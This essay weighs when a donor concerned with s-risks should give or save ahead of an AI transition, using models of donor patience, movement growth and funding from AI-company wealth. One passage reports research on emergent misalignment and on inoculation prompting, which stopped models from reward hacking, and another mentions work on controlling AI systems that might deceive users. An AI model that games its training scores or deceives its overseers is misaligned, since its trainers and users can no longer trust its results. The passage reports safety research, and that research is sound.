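MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries would probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If that forecast holds, a donor has only months to influence the text. She could support a temporary ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System, which would keep the larger questions open until people understand them better. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends delaying decisions about space. If such a delay succeeds, a reserve becomes more valuable because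 it could still influence those decisions later.

**Wider moral concern.** Persuading people to care about animals or unfamiliar minds usually takes a long time, and nobody knows how much of any change would survive the AI transition. A quicker approach might be to influence model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave. If companies instructed AI advisers to mention the interests of animals and digital minds, officials might hear about those interests when making important decisions.

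### Spending during the transition

Some of the work can wait even where a window closes early. DiGiovanni wants to leave the less urgent questions about bargaining, such as how an AI's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to cooperate, to future AI research assistants. On the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson apply the same idea to philanthropy as a whole, arguing that donors should not treat AGI as a deadline and should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30 to 50% instead.

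One reason to wait is that charities can grow only as fast as they can find and train people. Tristan Cook (2025), in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk had record applications for its summer fellowship but hired only four people, partly because it wanted to mentor each of them well. An organisation that could run copies of a good AI researcher could grow without needing mentors.

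Those copies would also get cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a leading model cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

Suppose an hour of research on conflict between AI systems costs $50 today and will cost $1 when AI can do it equally well. A donor with $100,000 can buy 2,000 hours now or 100,000 hours later. If early and late hours count equally toward the same total, waiting makes each dollar 50 times as useful. Other people's spending doesn't change this, because it lowers the value of early and late hours equally.

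Donors may also gain from waiting because AI should change relative prices and large institutions may adapt slowly. As AI makes thinking cheap, things it can't easily copy, such as a minister's trust, should become relatively expensive. A donor should therefore try to invest in those things early and leave spending on thinking until later. MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions do. Governments are likely to be slow, since officials working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain already can't easily use the best AI models. A small foundation with AI lawyers might draft protections for digital minds in dozens of countries before most ministries had assigned anyone to the subject. It could also direct AI researchers to neglected fields that need little equipment, such as population ethics.

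Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning. A commenter on Manifund's post quotes him as saying that by then we will either be dead or have lost, or be winning with plenty of funding and the best opportunities gone. But the transition may last months or years before anyone has clearly won or lost, and MacAskill wants to spend in that interval. "Winning" is also ambiguous for s-risks, because humans could control AI and grow very rich while ignoring the suffering of digital minds, so money for that cause might still be scarce. Another commenter there thought saving made more sense for donors who worry less about extinction than about the kind of future that follows, as many suffering-focused donors do.

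Manifund itself objects that although money would do the most when AI can replace human workers, people may have lost their influence over events by then. Current AI can already do many tasks, so Manifund would use it while humans still have some control. This objection is strongest for work that depends on persuading people. Even a finished proof about how AI systems should bargain is of little use if humans can no longer change how they bargain.

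On these arguments, a dollar spent later is roughly k × o times as effective as a dollar spent now, where k is how many times further a dollar goes with AI labour and o is the chance that the question is still open when the money is spent. If k is 50 for research on conflict, waiting is better whenever o is above 2%. For the 2028 election, o is zero, so waiting is not better however large k is.

MacAskill's own worry about k is that scaling up philanthropy may depend on learning from real-world experience, one step at a time, which no amount of AI thinking can speed up. Suppose a five-year project consists of three years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments, votes or people's trust. Even if AI made the thinking free and instant, the project would still take two years, and the transition might be over by then. Advice on bargaining between AIs has this problem too, since AI companies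 would have to trust it before using it in training. A donor could pay for the slow parts now and leave the calculations for later, but the slow parts need people who understand the subject, so she can't postpone all the research.

The hiring limit also matters less to small donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 to hire researchers and a community coordinator, pay for computing and keep a year's reserves. Our donor's $100,000 would have covered a quarter of that, while someone with a billion dollars to give would have found far too few people to hire.

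### Waiting in order to learn

Even if labour doesn't get cheaper, a donor may do better by giving later because she will know more. Philip Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, wrote that for a utilitarian-leaning donor this consideration "should swamp all else". He saw no good way to forecast the long-run effects of our actions, and concluded that attempts at charity are about as likely to do harm as good. Because more people were starting to study the problem, he thought a donor should invest and wait, or perhaps fund better research on priorities.

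Suppose a $100,000 project is equally likely to prevent ten units of suffering and to cause ten. Funding it now has an expected value of zero. If there is a 40% chance that research will soon show which outcome to expect, the donor can wait and fund the project only if it would prevent suffering. If the project is still possible by then, waiting prevents an expected 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 units, so waiting is better as long as there is any chance that it will be.

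A donor who is already 80% confident that the project helps gets 6 units on average by funding it now. If she waits, she can avoid the harmful case when the research succeeds and fund the project anyway when it doesn't, which gives 6.8. This small gain disappears if the opportunity has more than a 12% chance of closing in the meantime. If the transition comes around 2030, most of the deadlines in the table carry more risk than that. Trammell's advice is therefore much better for donors who have no idea whether an intervention helps than for those who are fairly sure.

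Many s-risk interventions could backfire. Legal rights for AI might speed up the loss of human control. DiGiovanni warns that attempts to keep cooperative bargaining possible could have large, harmful side effects, and Cook says his group has studied when promoting such bargaining might undermine it. The group calls this work "strategic readiness" and aims to establish when an intervention is safe and which events would signal that it is time to act. A donor holding a reserve could use the results to decide when to spend it.

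Other philosophers start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues defend the intuition that we should set aside consequences when we have no idea whether they are good or bad. In one version, a donor considers which option would be best for each possible beneficiary, ignores those for whom she can't tell, and decides based on the rest. A mosquito net clearly benefits the child who sleeps under it, so if the donor can't tell whether nets are good or bad for beings in the far future, she ignores those beings and buys the nets.

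The main objection to this approach is that it can produce circular preferences, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with such preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of applying their rule over time avoids this loss. They conclude that donors should generally favour helping people in the near term.

Trammell's donor invests because she hopes for an answer, while a donor who follows Kollin and colleagues acts on what she can already see. If the answer is likely to come before the transition, a reserve makes sense even for someone who is completely unsure today. If it will probably come too late, she would be giving up relief she understands for knowledge she may not be able to use.

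By 2028 any donor will know more, without paying for it, about how fast AI is advancing and whether governments have begun to write laws for digital minds. But she can't learn whether a particular intervention backfires unless someone pays to study or try it. Trammell agreed with a reader that money can speed up research on priorities, and said that funding it might well be better than waiting. In 2018 he saw few good openings, and noted that the Global Priorities Institute was still holding cash while it decided which economists to hire. Manifund adds that donors learn from looking back at past grants, which requires making grants early enough to see how they turn out.

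For the completely uncertain project, the donor could spend $20,000 on research. If that raises the chance of an answer in time from 40% to 60%, and the remaining $80,000 pays for four fifths of the project, her expected result rises from 2 units to 2.4. This works only if the research is good and the results reach her. Cook says that much of his group's work on strategic readiness remains non-public, so a donor who only watches from outside may never see the findings she is waiting for.

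## Spending now on people, research and organisations

Field-building is spending on people, research and organisations that will allow donors to use later money well. A donor who funds a young researcher's first year of work on s-risks has less money afterwards, just as if she had bought malaria nets. But if the researcher stays in the field, trains others or persuades someone else to give, people who share the donor's aims will have more resources in five years than they have now. Field-building is therefore an investment. Its returns are people and knowledge instead of cash, and they may be higher than the returns on shares.

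A patient outlook therefore doesn't by itself favour saving money. Someone who cares mainly about the next century should compare a share fund with everything else that might grow over that time, including training programmes and better voting systems. A project that turned each dollar into the equivalent of $100,000 after a hundred years would return about 12% a year and suit her well, but it would be useless to a donor who expects the decisive years to come around 2030. A donor's timeline affects how quickly results must arrive more than whether to build the field.

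One objection to this argument is that high early returns can be temporary. The gains from a cash gift to a poor family eventually spread through the whole economy, so they aren't a reason to give early. Field-building avoids this problem only if the people it brings in keep working towards the donor's aims. A recruit who wants to reduce suffering can move to the next best use of her time or money when recruiting is no longer worthwhile, and can put her savings into shares if nothing better is available. But her judgement also needs to be about as good as the donor's would have been. If a grant tripled the field's resources in seven years but only 40% of them still served the donor's aims, it would have returned 1.2 times the money, less than the 1.43 times the donor might have earned from shares.

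### The haste consideration

The best-known argument for recruiting early is the haste consideration, which M. Wage set out in a blog post for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If you persuade one other person to become as committed and effective an altruist as you are, you have done as much good as a lifetime of your own work. If that takes N years, the yearly return r on your effort is given by

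$$(1+r)^N = 2$$

If it takes two years to find and persuade one such person (N = 2), r is √2 − 1, or about 41% a year. If it takes ten years, the return is still 7.2% a year. Recruiting earns more than shares that return 5.2% as long as N is below about 14.

Brian Tomasik calculates in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* that if an activist movement was growing by 50% a year in the 1970s, a year of work for it in 1975 would have been worth 58 years of work in 1985 and almost 192,000 in 2005. A founder like the philosopher Peter Singer might conceivably have had that much influence, but very few people do, and the modern animal movement would probably have emerged in some form without him.

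Movements stop growing when they run out of people to persuade. Tomasik's example is a movement that grows along an S-curve, starting at 1 and levelling off at 50 in its ninth year. If its founders manage to begin with 2 instead of 1, the whole curve moves forward by a year:

| Year | Size | Size with a year's head start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 75% |
| 5 | 14 | 24 | 71% |
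| 7 | 36 | 46 | 28% |
| 8 | 46 | 50 | 9% |
| 9 and later | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Over 23 years, the movement's yearly sizes add up to 884 without the head start and 933 with it. The return looked like 100% in the first year but is 5.5% over the whole period, roughly what shares earn. The early recruits mostly help the movement reach the same size sooner.

Tomasik makes an exception for AGI. If the values of whoever controls the first AGI systems become permanent, a movement's influence depends on its size when those systems arrive. In the table, starting a year earlier makes a movement 71% larger if AGI arrives in year 5, but no larger if it arrives in year 12. Short timelines therefore restore much of the case for starting early, provided the movement is still growing quickly when AGI arrives.

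His exception applies best to support, such as voters or company staff who care about digital minds. For research, the amount of work finished in time matters more than the number of researchers when the transition arrives. Suppose one person can either do research for all T years before the transition, or spend the first N years recruiting an equally good researcher and then work alongside them. Recruiting gives 2(T − N) years of research, which is more than T only if T is greater than 2N. If recruiting takes two years, it adds no research when the transition is four years away, but gives 16 years of research instead of 10 when the transition is ten years away. A donor who expects the transition in 2028 should therefore pay people who can already do the research, and one who expects it in the late 2030s should put more into training.

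The S-curve can also understate the value of starting early. Concern for wild animals might never become common unless somebody argues for it, and Tomasik thinks early work can decide which of several futures, each lasting billions of years, comes about. If a movement that started now would eventually win over 10% of the population, and one that started in fifty years only 5%, the delay would halve its final size. But most past movements have shrunk or disappeared, some because they won and others because people lost interest.

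Recruiting gets harder well before a movement reaches its limit, since the first members are usually the easiest to attract. Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, includes this in a model of how a movement should divide its people and money between direct work, recruiting and earning. With one set of example values, a team of five with $20,000 recruits about five people a year. Ten times as many people and dollars bring in only about 2.8 (10^0.44) times as many recruits, so fifty recruiters would bring in about 14 people a year, or 28% of their own number, and 500 would bring in 38, or under 8%. In the long run, the movement in the model grows by about 3% a year.

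Sempere also found that for many plausible values, the share of effort going to direct work rather than recruiting eventually falls towards zero. He calls this an "asymptotic Ponzi" condition, after the fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In his simulation this is still far off after a thousand years, when about 40% of members do direct work and only 0.65% recruit. The paper is marked as work in progress, and its model assumes an infinite planning horizon and a yearly hazard of only 0.5%, so it is a poor guide to the next five years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment Tomasik quotes, gave a more practical reason to avoid pure recruiting. He thought an organisation would attract more people if it spent a large part of its time, perhaps half, on direct work.

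### What later money can't buy

MacAskill favours saving most money for the intelligence explosion, but he supports some spending now. In a passage that Manifund quotes, he distinguishes three options: making grants a donor would have made anyway, investing, and spending now so that she can give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He expects that the third "will often actually look the best".

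Manifund agrees with much of this, but thinks ordinary grants achieve most of the same benefits because they create the organisations that will need money later. A new organisation has to find out what work is useful, and its staff need time to build trust with each other and with outsiders. Donors also need practice, both in reviewing their early grants and in handling larger sums. Manifund doubts that people can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones. Its example is MacKenzie Scott, who gave away billions within a few years of her divorce from Jeff Bezos, though Manifund doesn't examine how her grants worked out.

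Suppose ten people do good research on s-risks today. Each can train one newcomer a year, half the newcomers stay, and 15% of established researchers leave each year. The field then grows by 35% a year and has 33 researchers after four years. If nobody pays for training in the first two years, and the field only replaces those who leave, it has 18 after the same four years. Money that arrives in the fourth year can't supply the missing 15 people. AI systems might fill the gap, but someone has to choose their questions and judge their answers, and the donor would want that person to have several years' experience.

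A donor can work out how much field-building has to improve later spending to be worthwhile. If she spends a fraction f of her budget on it, and the rest then does a fraction x more good, she comes out ahead when

$$(1-f)(1+x) > 1$$

If a donor spends $20,000 of her $100,000 now, the remaining $80,000 must do at least 25% more good per dollar to make up for it. That is a large improvement to expect from one grant if only her own money benefits. But a researcher trained with the grant is just as useful to other donors with the same aims. If together they hold $10 million for the AI transition, the $20,000 pays for itself by making their spending 0.2% more effective.

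Nate Soares, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, wrote that he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That implies a discount rate of at least 15% a year. Tomasik thinks this is partly sensible, because early money can attract later money and an established organisation will have more influence once its field becomes popular. But he argues that a guaranteed later gift isn't a reason to hurry, because the early dollar simply adds to the total. He also warns against applying one organisation's discount rate to all charity. A rate 10 percentage points above the return on shares would mean that a dollar did 17 times as much good in 1970 as in 2000, even though new causes had replaced many of the old ones by 2000.

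### The organisations that work on s-risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records no expenses in 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and $28,422 in 2014. The Center's *CLR Budget 2024* gives a median estimate of about $2.86 million, about 100 times the 2014 figure. Staff account for 56% of the estimate and computing for about 4%. The budget excludes the fund through which the Center makes grants to others.

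This growth has not been smooth. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* shows income falling from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024, while spending rose from £1.72 million to £2.36 million. By 2024 the Center was spending slightly more than it received, but surplus donations from earlier years had in effect given it a reserve it could use when donations fell.

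The Center for Reducing Suffering is far smaller. According to its 2025 appeal, its team had just grown from three people to seven, equivalent to about five working full time. One founder needs no regular salary and the rest accept moderate pay. A gift of $100,000 would cover about six months of its expected budget, compared with less than two weeks of the larger group's. But its cost per person may rise if it has to hire people who need ordinary salaries.

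It says more money would pay for introductory fellowships for new researchers, further research, outreach through conferences and better communications, and some new approaches. The fellowships are the clearest case of field-building, though recruits who start in 2027 may have only a few years to contribute. The case for funding its books and essays depends more on slow changes in opinion, and its appeal lists its publications without evidence of what readers did as a result.

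The Center on Long-Term Risk has been as short of people as of money. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the executive director stepped down in January, the new research director left in August, and the organisation cut back its community-building during the transition. The $400,000 it sought would help pay for up to four more researchers and a coordinator to find promising people and keep in touch with those inside AI companies.

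By mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk was shortest of staff in its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are methods for making conflict between AI systems less destructive. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Only one of that summer's eight research fellows worked on the subject, with an outside mentor. The Center responded with a four-week online course in August, requiring five to seven hours a week, and planned to recruit from it. Anyone hired that way would probably not do much independent work until 2027, which leaves little time if AI systems begin making binding commitments in 2030.

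Recruits also leave. The Center hired Daniel Tan from its 2025 summer fellowship, and by the following May he was on sabbatical with another group's alignment team, a move that might become permanent. A donor who funded the fellowship to build up s-risk research would get less than she had hoped from such a move, although AI safety as a whole loses nothing and the Center may gain an ally.

The best evidence that this spending produces usable results comes from the work on model personalities. The Center helped run the insecure-code experiment that showed what is now called emergent misalignment, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed it up. The Center also led research on inoculation prompting, which means asking a model for the bad behaviour during training. Anthropic found that this prevented reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, and the wider misalignment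 that resulted. Two of the Center's 2026 publications cover confounders in the earlier results and an improved version of the method.

That is a good record for an organisation of this size. It is weaker evidence of progress on s-risks, because a technique that makes models less malicious in today's experiments may not affect how advanced AI systems treat each other in a conflict. Others might have found the same results a year later, so the grants may mainly have sped up the findings, as early recruits speed up growth in Tomasik's S-curve. The work on safe Pareto improvements is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the Center held a workshop on its proposals for AI companies, where participants stressed that the concepts needed more work. It used their feedback in a new research agenda in April. It has since tested whether models make rash commitments and begun a benchmark for reasoning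 about safe Pareto improvements, but it hasn't reported that any company has adopted its proposals.

Some neighbouring groups are shorter of money than of people. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and the governance of space, all of which bear on s-risks. It had a strong pool of applicants but expected that limited funding might force it to hire fewer researchers than it thought best. A donor can learn a lot by asking a charity whether it turned down good candidates last year for lack of money, or had money but couldn't find them.

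### When money comes too fast

A large sum can damage a small field. On the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the risk that overspending attracts grifters or distorts the field. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that showy spending habits in effective altruism, such as travel that looks more like adventure than work, could get "turbocharged" when large donations return.

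A sudden increase in funding could harm a field this small. Two organisations devoted to s-risks together spend roughly $3 million a year, excluding their grants to others. A donor who suddenly offered $10 million a year would decide most of what the field studied, and researchers would have a strong reason to agree with her. Senior staff would spend their time interviewing and supervising instead of doing research. The donor would also have trouble finding independent experts to tell her if the work had got worse, because so few would be outside the organisations she funded.

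This objection applies to a large reserve as well as to a large grant today. Money saved until 2030 and then released within a year or two would reach the field faster than almost any gift made now, which would be a problem unless AI workers could absorb it. Steady grants in the meantime would give organisations time to grow and let the donor see which ones used the money well. For the donor with $100,000, the problem arises only at the smallest charities. She could offer the Center for Reducing Suffering about $35,000 a year for three years, with roughly $5,000 of the total from investment growth, and tell it now so that it can hire someone for longer than a year.

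## How other donors' money changes the timing

Giving a small charity $35,000 a year for three years works best if its other income stays steady. If a new donor gives it $5 million next summer, the first gift will have mattered a great deal, but the last will hardly matter. If the charity's main supporter drops out instead, the last gift may keep it open. So the donor also has to guess when other people will pay for the work she wants to fund.

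### Donors who differ in patience

Economists have nearly always assumed that everyone who funds a cause discounts the future at the same rate. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, drops that assumption. He cites a survey of the effective altruism community in which, of the 377 people who answered a question about time preference, 44% gave later benefits full weight and 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more. His model has two donors with fixed budgets who fund the same good and differ only in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient donor spends nothing early and the impatient donor spends nothing late.

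For example, an impatient donor has $120,000 and a patient donor has $80,000, and both support the same charity this year and in one later year. Savings earn nothing, and η is 1, so an extra dollar does half as much good in a year when the charity has twice as much money. The patient donor counts both years equally, so they want total spending to be the same in each. The impatient donor gives the later year a third of the weight, so they want total spending to be three times as high this year as in the later year.

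| What the donors do | Total this year | Total later |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits her own money as if she were alone | $130,000 | $70,000 |
| Patient donor splits evenly, impatient donor adjusts | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Both adjust | $120,000 | $80,000 |

In the second row, the impatient donor gets exactly the split she wants, because she can count on the patient donor's $40,000 for the later year and spend more of her own money now. To the patient donor, a dollar does three times as much good if it is saved for the later year, so she saves everything. The impatient donor spends everything, and neither has any money left to move.

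Adding a third year shows what the impatient donor gains by moving first. Suppose she has $200,000, the patient donor has $50,000, and she gives each year a third of the weight of the year before. If both donors had to commit to their plans at the same time, she would spend $150,000 in the first year and $50,000 in the second, and the patient donor would cover the third. If she moves first, she can spend about $173,000 in the first year and leave only $27,000 for the second. The patient donor wants total spending to be equal in the last two years, so he moves about $11,500 of his own money from the third year to the second.

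Saving matters most to a patient donor who holds a small share of a cause's funding. Trammell finds that when impatient people control most of the funding, a law forcing her to spend a minimum each year sets back her goals almost as much as confiscating her whole budget would, because her money would have done most of its good after the others had spent theirs.

In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell applied this reasoning to COVID-19. Governments and impatient philanthropists were already willing to spend on the pandemic, so he thought patient donors should wait until they were rich enough to do more about similar crises, or until a crisis arose with unusually long-lasting effects. A donor who thinks the AI transition could determine how animals or digital minds are treated for centuries has good reason to think such a crisis is close.

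### When most of the money arrives later

Trammell's model holds each donor's budget fixed, so it leaves out new donors. Suppose a third donor will give the charity $600,000 in the later year and can't give any of it sooner. The patient donor should then reverse her plan and spend her $80,000 this year. Even after she does, the charity has $200,000 this year and $600,000 later, and a dollar does three times as much good this year as it would later.

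In its reply to MacAskill, Manifund argues that donors to AI causes are in this position. Its example is a donor who could give $1 billion this year, half of all the funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. Meanwhile, people whose wealth is already in AI companies are preparing to give $100 billion a year, and their shares would grow tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion would then be a hundredth of all giving.

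The tenfold growth makes no difference to this result. If D is her money, F₀ what others give now and F₁ what they would give later at today's share prices, then a return R that everyone earns cancels out:

$$\text{share now} = \frac{D}{D+F_0}, \qquad \text{share later} = \frac{R D}{R D + R F_1} = \frac{D}{D+F_1}$$

If F₀ is $1 billion and F₁ is $100 billion, her share falls from half to about 1%. Even the 10-to-100-times returns that MacAskill and Davidson hope for can't help her if the other donors earn them too.

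But the two shares are fractions of different totals. One billion dollars can be half of the funding only in a narrow field, since Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025. The later $100 billion a year covers everything AI wealth might fund, including hospitals and universities. If a tenth of it went to her field, her share would be 9%.

Treating impact as proportional to the share of funding also means setting η to 1. For other values of η, an extra dollar saved until later does R × (A₀/A₁)^η times as much good as a dollar given now, where A₀ is total funding now and A₁ is total funding later. The table applies this formula to Manifund's numbers, with R = 10.

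| η | All the AI money enters her field | A tenth of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.38 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Open Philanthropy's old estimate of η for GiveWell's top charities was 0.38. At that value, waiting does about as much good as spending now under Manifund's assumptions, and more under the milder ones. But nobody has measured η over anything like a 50-fold or 500-fold increase in funding, and it would probably rise as the good programmes became fully funded.

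A donor's share of total spending matters most in contests, such as elections or hiring from a small pool of experts, where a dollar counts for less when rivals or colleagues spend more. It matters much less for research with a fixed deadline, where other people's spending lowers the value of early and late work equally. Where nobody else will fund the work, no other spending dilutes the donor's contribution.

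Manifund runs a platform that passes donors' money on to projects, so it has an interest in the answer. Its suggestions for spending a few hundred million dollars at once include $100 million for its own regranting programme.

### How much AI money there is, and when it can move

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) divides the giving that could follow into three parts. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme, and the company matches their pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings.

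The other very large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion in May, according to *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026).

| Source | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | $76 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
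| Anthropic founders | $112 billion | Partly around May 2027, the rest by late 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | Already giving, at least $1 billion in 2026 |

The total of about $480 billion is only a rough guide because it combines values from different dates and share prices. Yearly giving will be far smaller. In May, Ransohoff put the assets at about $370 billion, which comes to $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. Ransohoff thought yearly giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports both figures and a similar estimate of $40 billion from Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving. Manifund's $100 billion a year is therefore at the top of the range.

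Even $37 billion a year may be slow to arrive. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the company's filing calls them "revocable". Staff can leave money in donor-advised funds for as long as they like. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that Anthropic set up its own fund as a company rather than a foundation, so the law doesn't require the fund to pay out a minimum each year.

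The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, though he expects people who see both peril and promise in AI to act with more urgency, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The head of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic staff, also expects them to give quickly, but his company benefits when they put money into its accounts.

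For a donor deciding in late 2026, the lockups matter more than the total amounts. Most of the Anthropic money can't be moved for about six months, and much of it can't be moved for a year. A charity that might benefit from this money could still run short before it arrives.

### Which causes the new money will reach

Many Anthropic founders and employees have ties to effective altruism, and at least 50 current or former staff have promised to give away 10% of their income, according to *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. The article adds that animal welfare is among the causes that interest them most. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* forecasts historically large increases in funding for AI safety and "AI for good". Fortune reported in March 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had hired people to lead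 its work on health and on the problems that more capable AI creates.

Expected donations are already affecting global health funding. Coefficient Giving raised its health spending partly because it anticipated new donors, and it expects to give away about $2 billion this year, half of it through GiveWell. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving considers the increase a one-off surge. If the surge ends before Anthropic staff start giving in earnest, good health programmes could be short of money for part of 2027, and a donor who had kept some money in reserve could fill the gap.

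New money can lower the value of a later health dollar only so far, because cash transfers can absorb enormous sums as long as very poor people exist. GiveDirectly has been building a supply chain for cheap mobile phones so that it can reach many more of them. A dollar spent on nets in the Congo does four or five times as much good as a dollar in cash, so a donor who saves for nets and finds them all paid for can still give cash and do a quarter or a fifth as much good per dollar. That is a serious loss even if she has earned 5% a year on her savings.

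**Farm and wild animals** receive far less funding, so the same gift from a new donor makes a bigger difference. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He also thinks midsize donors will play an unusually large role, since effective altruists have learned not to depend on one funder. This gives a donor some reason to fund animal work before the lockups end, but nobody has published an estimate of how much new money will arrive.

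**S-risk work** gets very little money, partly, according to Tobias Baumann, because the largest effective altruist funder, now called Coefficient Giving, didn't focus on s-risks. AI safety in general still gets far more. Coefficient Giving's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their users, would fund the two main s-risk organisations for about twelve years.

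A tiny part of the AI money would change that. If one thousandth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year went to s-risks, funding would rise from roughly $3 million to $40 million, and with η at 1 an extra dollar would do about a thirteenth as much good as today. A donor who invested for three years at 5.2% would have 16% more to spend, but that growth alone justifies waiting only if the chance of such an influx is below about 15%. This applies to salaries, training and campaigns, which need money every year. For research that AI can do cheaply later, the fall in the cost of labour could outweigh the effect of the added funding.

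If the new donors fund AI safety and ignore s-risks, the s-risk field will be about as short of money in 2029 as it is now, and the donor will lose less by waiting. However, the organisations she funds will still have to compete for staff with better-funded AI safety organisations. Redwood and the Center on Long-Term Risk hire from overlapping groups of people, and if salaries rise by more than 16% over those three years, her savings will buy less research by humans than they would today.

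New donors will probably also fund some parts of s-risk work more readily than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are already interested in research on malicious model personalities, and safety funders may well take it up on their own. I think they are less likely to fund methods of limiting the damage when AI systems threaten each other, because the work is abstract and few people know it exists. A donor who agrees could leave the research on personalities to others and keep funding the work on threats. For that donor, the new money is a reason to choose carefully within the field, but only a weak reason to spend sooner.

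### Small donors and large ones

On the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson make a case for waiting that depends largely on the size of the budget, and they consider it much weaker for small donors. MacAskill estimates that the opportunities worth funding now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A donor with $10 billion would soon use those up and have only worse grants left, so she may do better to invest until AI can run projects for her. But a donor with $100,000 can choose from the best opportunities this year.

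A large donor also has to consider how other donors will respond. If she announces that she is holding a billion dollars for 2030, less patient donors can spend more today and leave the later years to her, as in the three-year example. A small donor can take everyone else's giving as fixed, except perhaps at a charity with a handful of staff, and give wherever her money does the most good. In Trammell's model, that means the year when the cause has the least money relative to what she thinks it needs, and if her gift is small enough, all of it should go to that year.

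Small donors can also give in ways that a big fund can't or won't. They can pay a researcher's rent for three months after one conversation, while a foundation might need that long to approve the grant. American law caps each person's direct gifts to a federal candidate at roughly $7,000 for the primary and general elections together, so a thousand modest donors can directly give a candidate more than one billionaire can. Anthropic has said its fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving.

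Independence from the AI companies also matters, because a group that investigates Anthropic or OpenAI loses credibility if its funding comes from their shares. TNW notes that a fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for checking AI systems, perhaps when such checks matter most. A donor with savings in inflation-protected bonds could then keep a small watchdog open.

She could also swap timing with a richer donor. Suppose an Anthropic employee wants an s-risk charity to hire a researcher this winter but can't sell her shares until the spring. Our donor gives the charity $30,000 now, and in return the employee promises to give $33,000 next summer to a malaria charity of our donor's choice. The researcher starts half a year sooner, and the malaria charity gets 10% more than our donor could have given it today. Our donor probably couldn't enforce the promise, so the arrangement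 depends on trust. The two of them should state the promise in dollars, because the shares could be worth half as much by then.

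## Working out a yearly spending rate under uncertain timelines

An individual donor can choose any yearly spending rate, unlike an American foundation, which has a 5% minimum. She can work out a suitable rate from how fast her savings grow, how likely they are to become useless, and how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as she spends more.

### A rule for a single donor

Suppose one fund pays for all the work on a cause. Let r be the yearly growth in the fund's buying power, which is its real return minus the yearly rise in the price of relief. If shares return 5.2% and the price of relief rises by 2.2% a year, r is 3%.

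A dollar that the donor holds back for a year buys r more, but she counts it for δ less. She should therefore move money into later years until she is spending so much more there that the gain disappears. An extra dollar loses η% of its value for each 1% rise in spending, so the gain disappears once her spending grows by (r − δ)/η a year. The fund has to grow at the same pace to keep this up. It earns r, and she can spend what is left over:

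$$\text{share of the fund spent each year} = r - \frac{r-\delta}{\eta}$$

The same formula describes a household living off its savings, a textbook case economists call the cake-eating problem. Trammell starts with this case and then adds other donors.

| | r = 3%, δ = 1% | r = 3%, δ = 11% | r = 30%, δ = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | No finite answer | 19% | No finite answer |
| η = 1 | 1% | 11% | 11% |
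| η = 2 | 2% | 7% | 20.5% |

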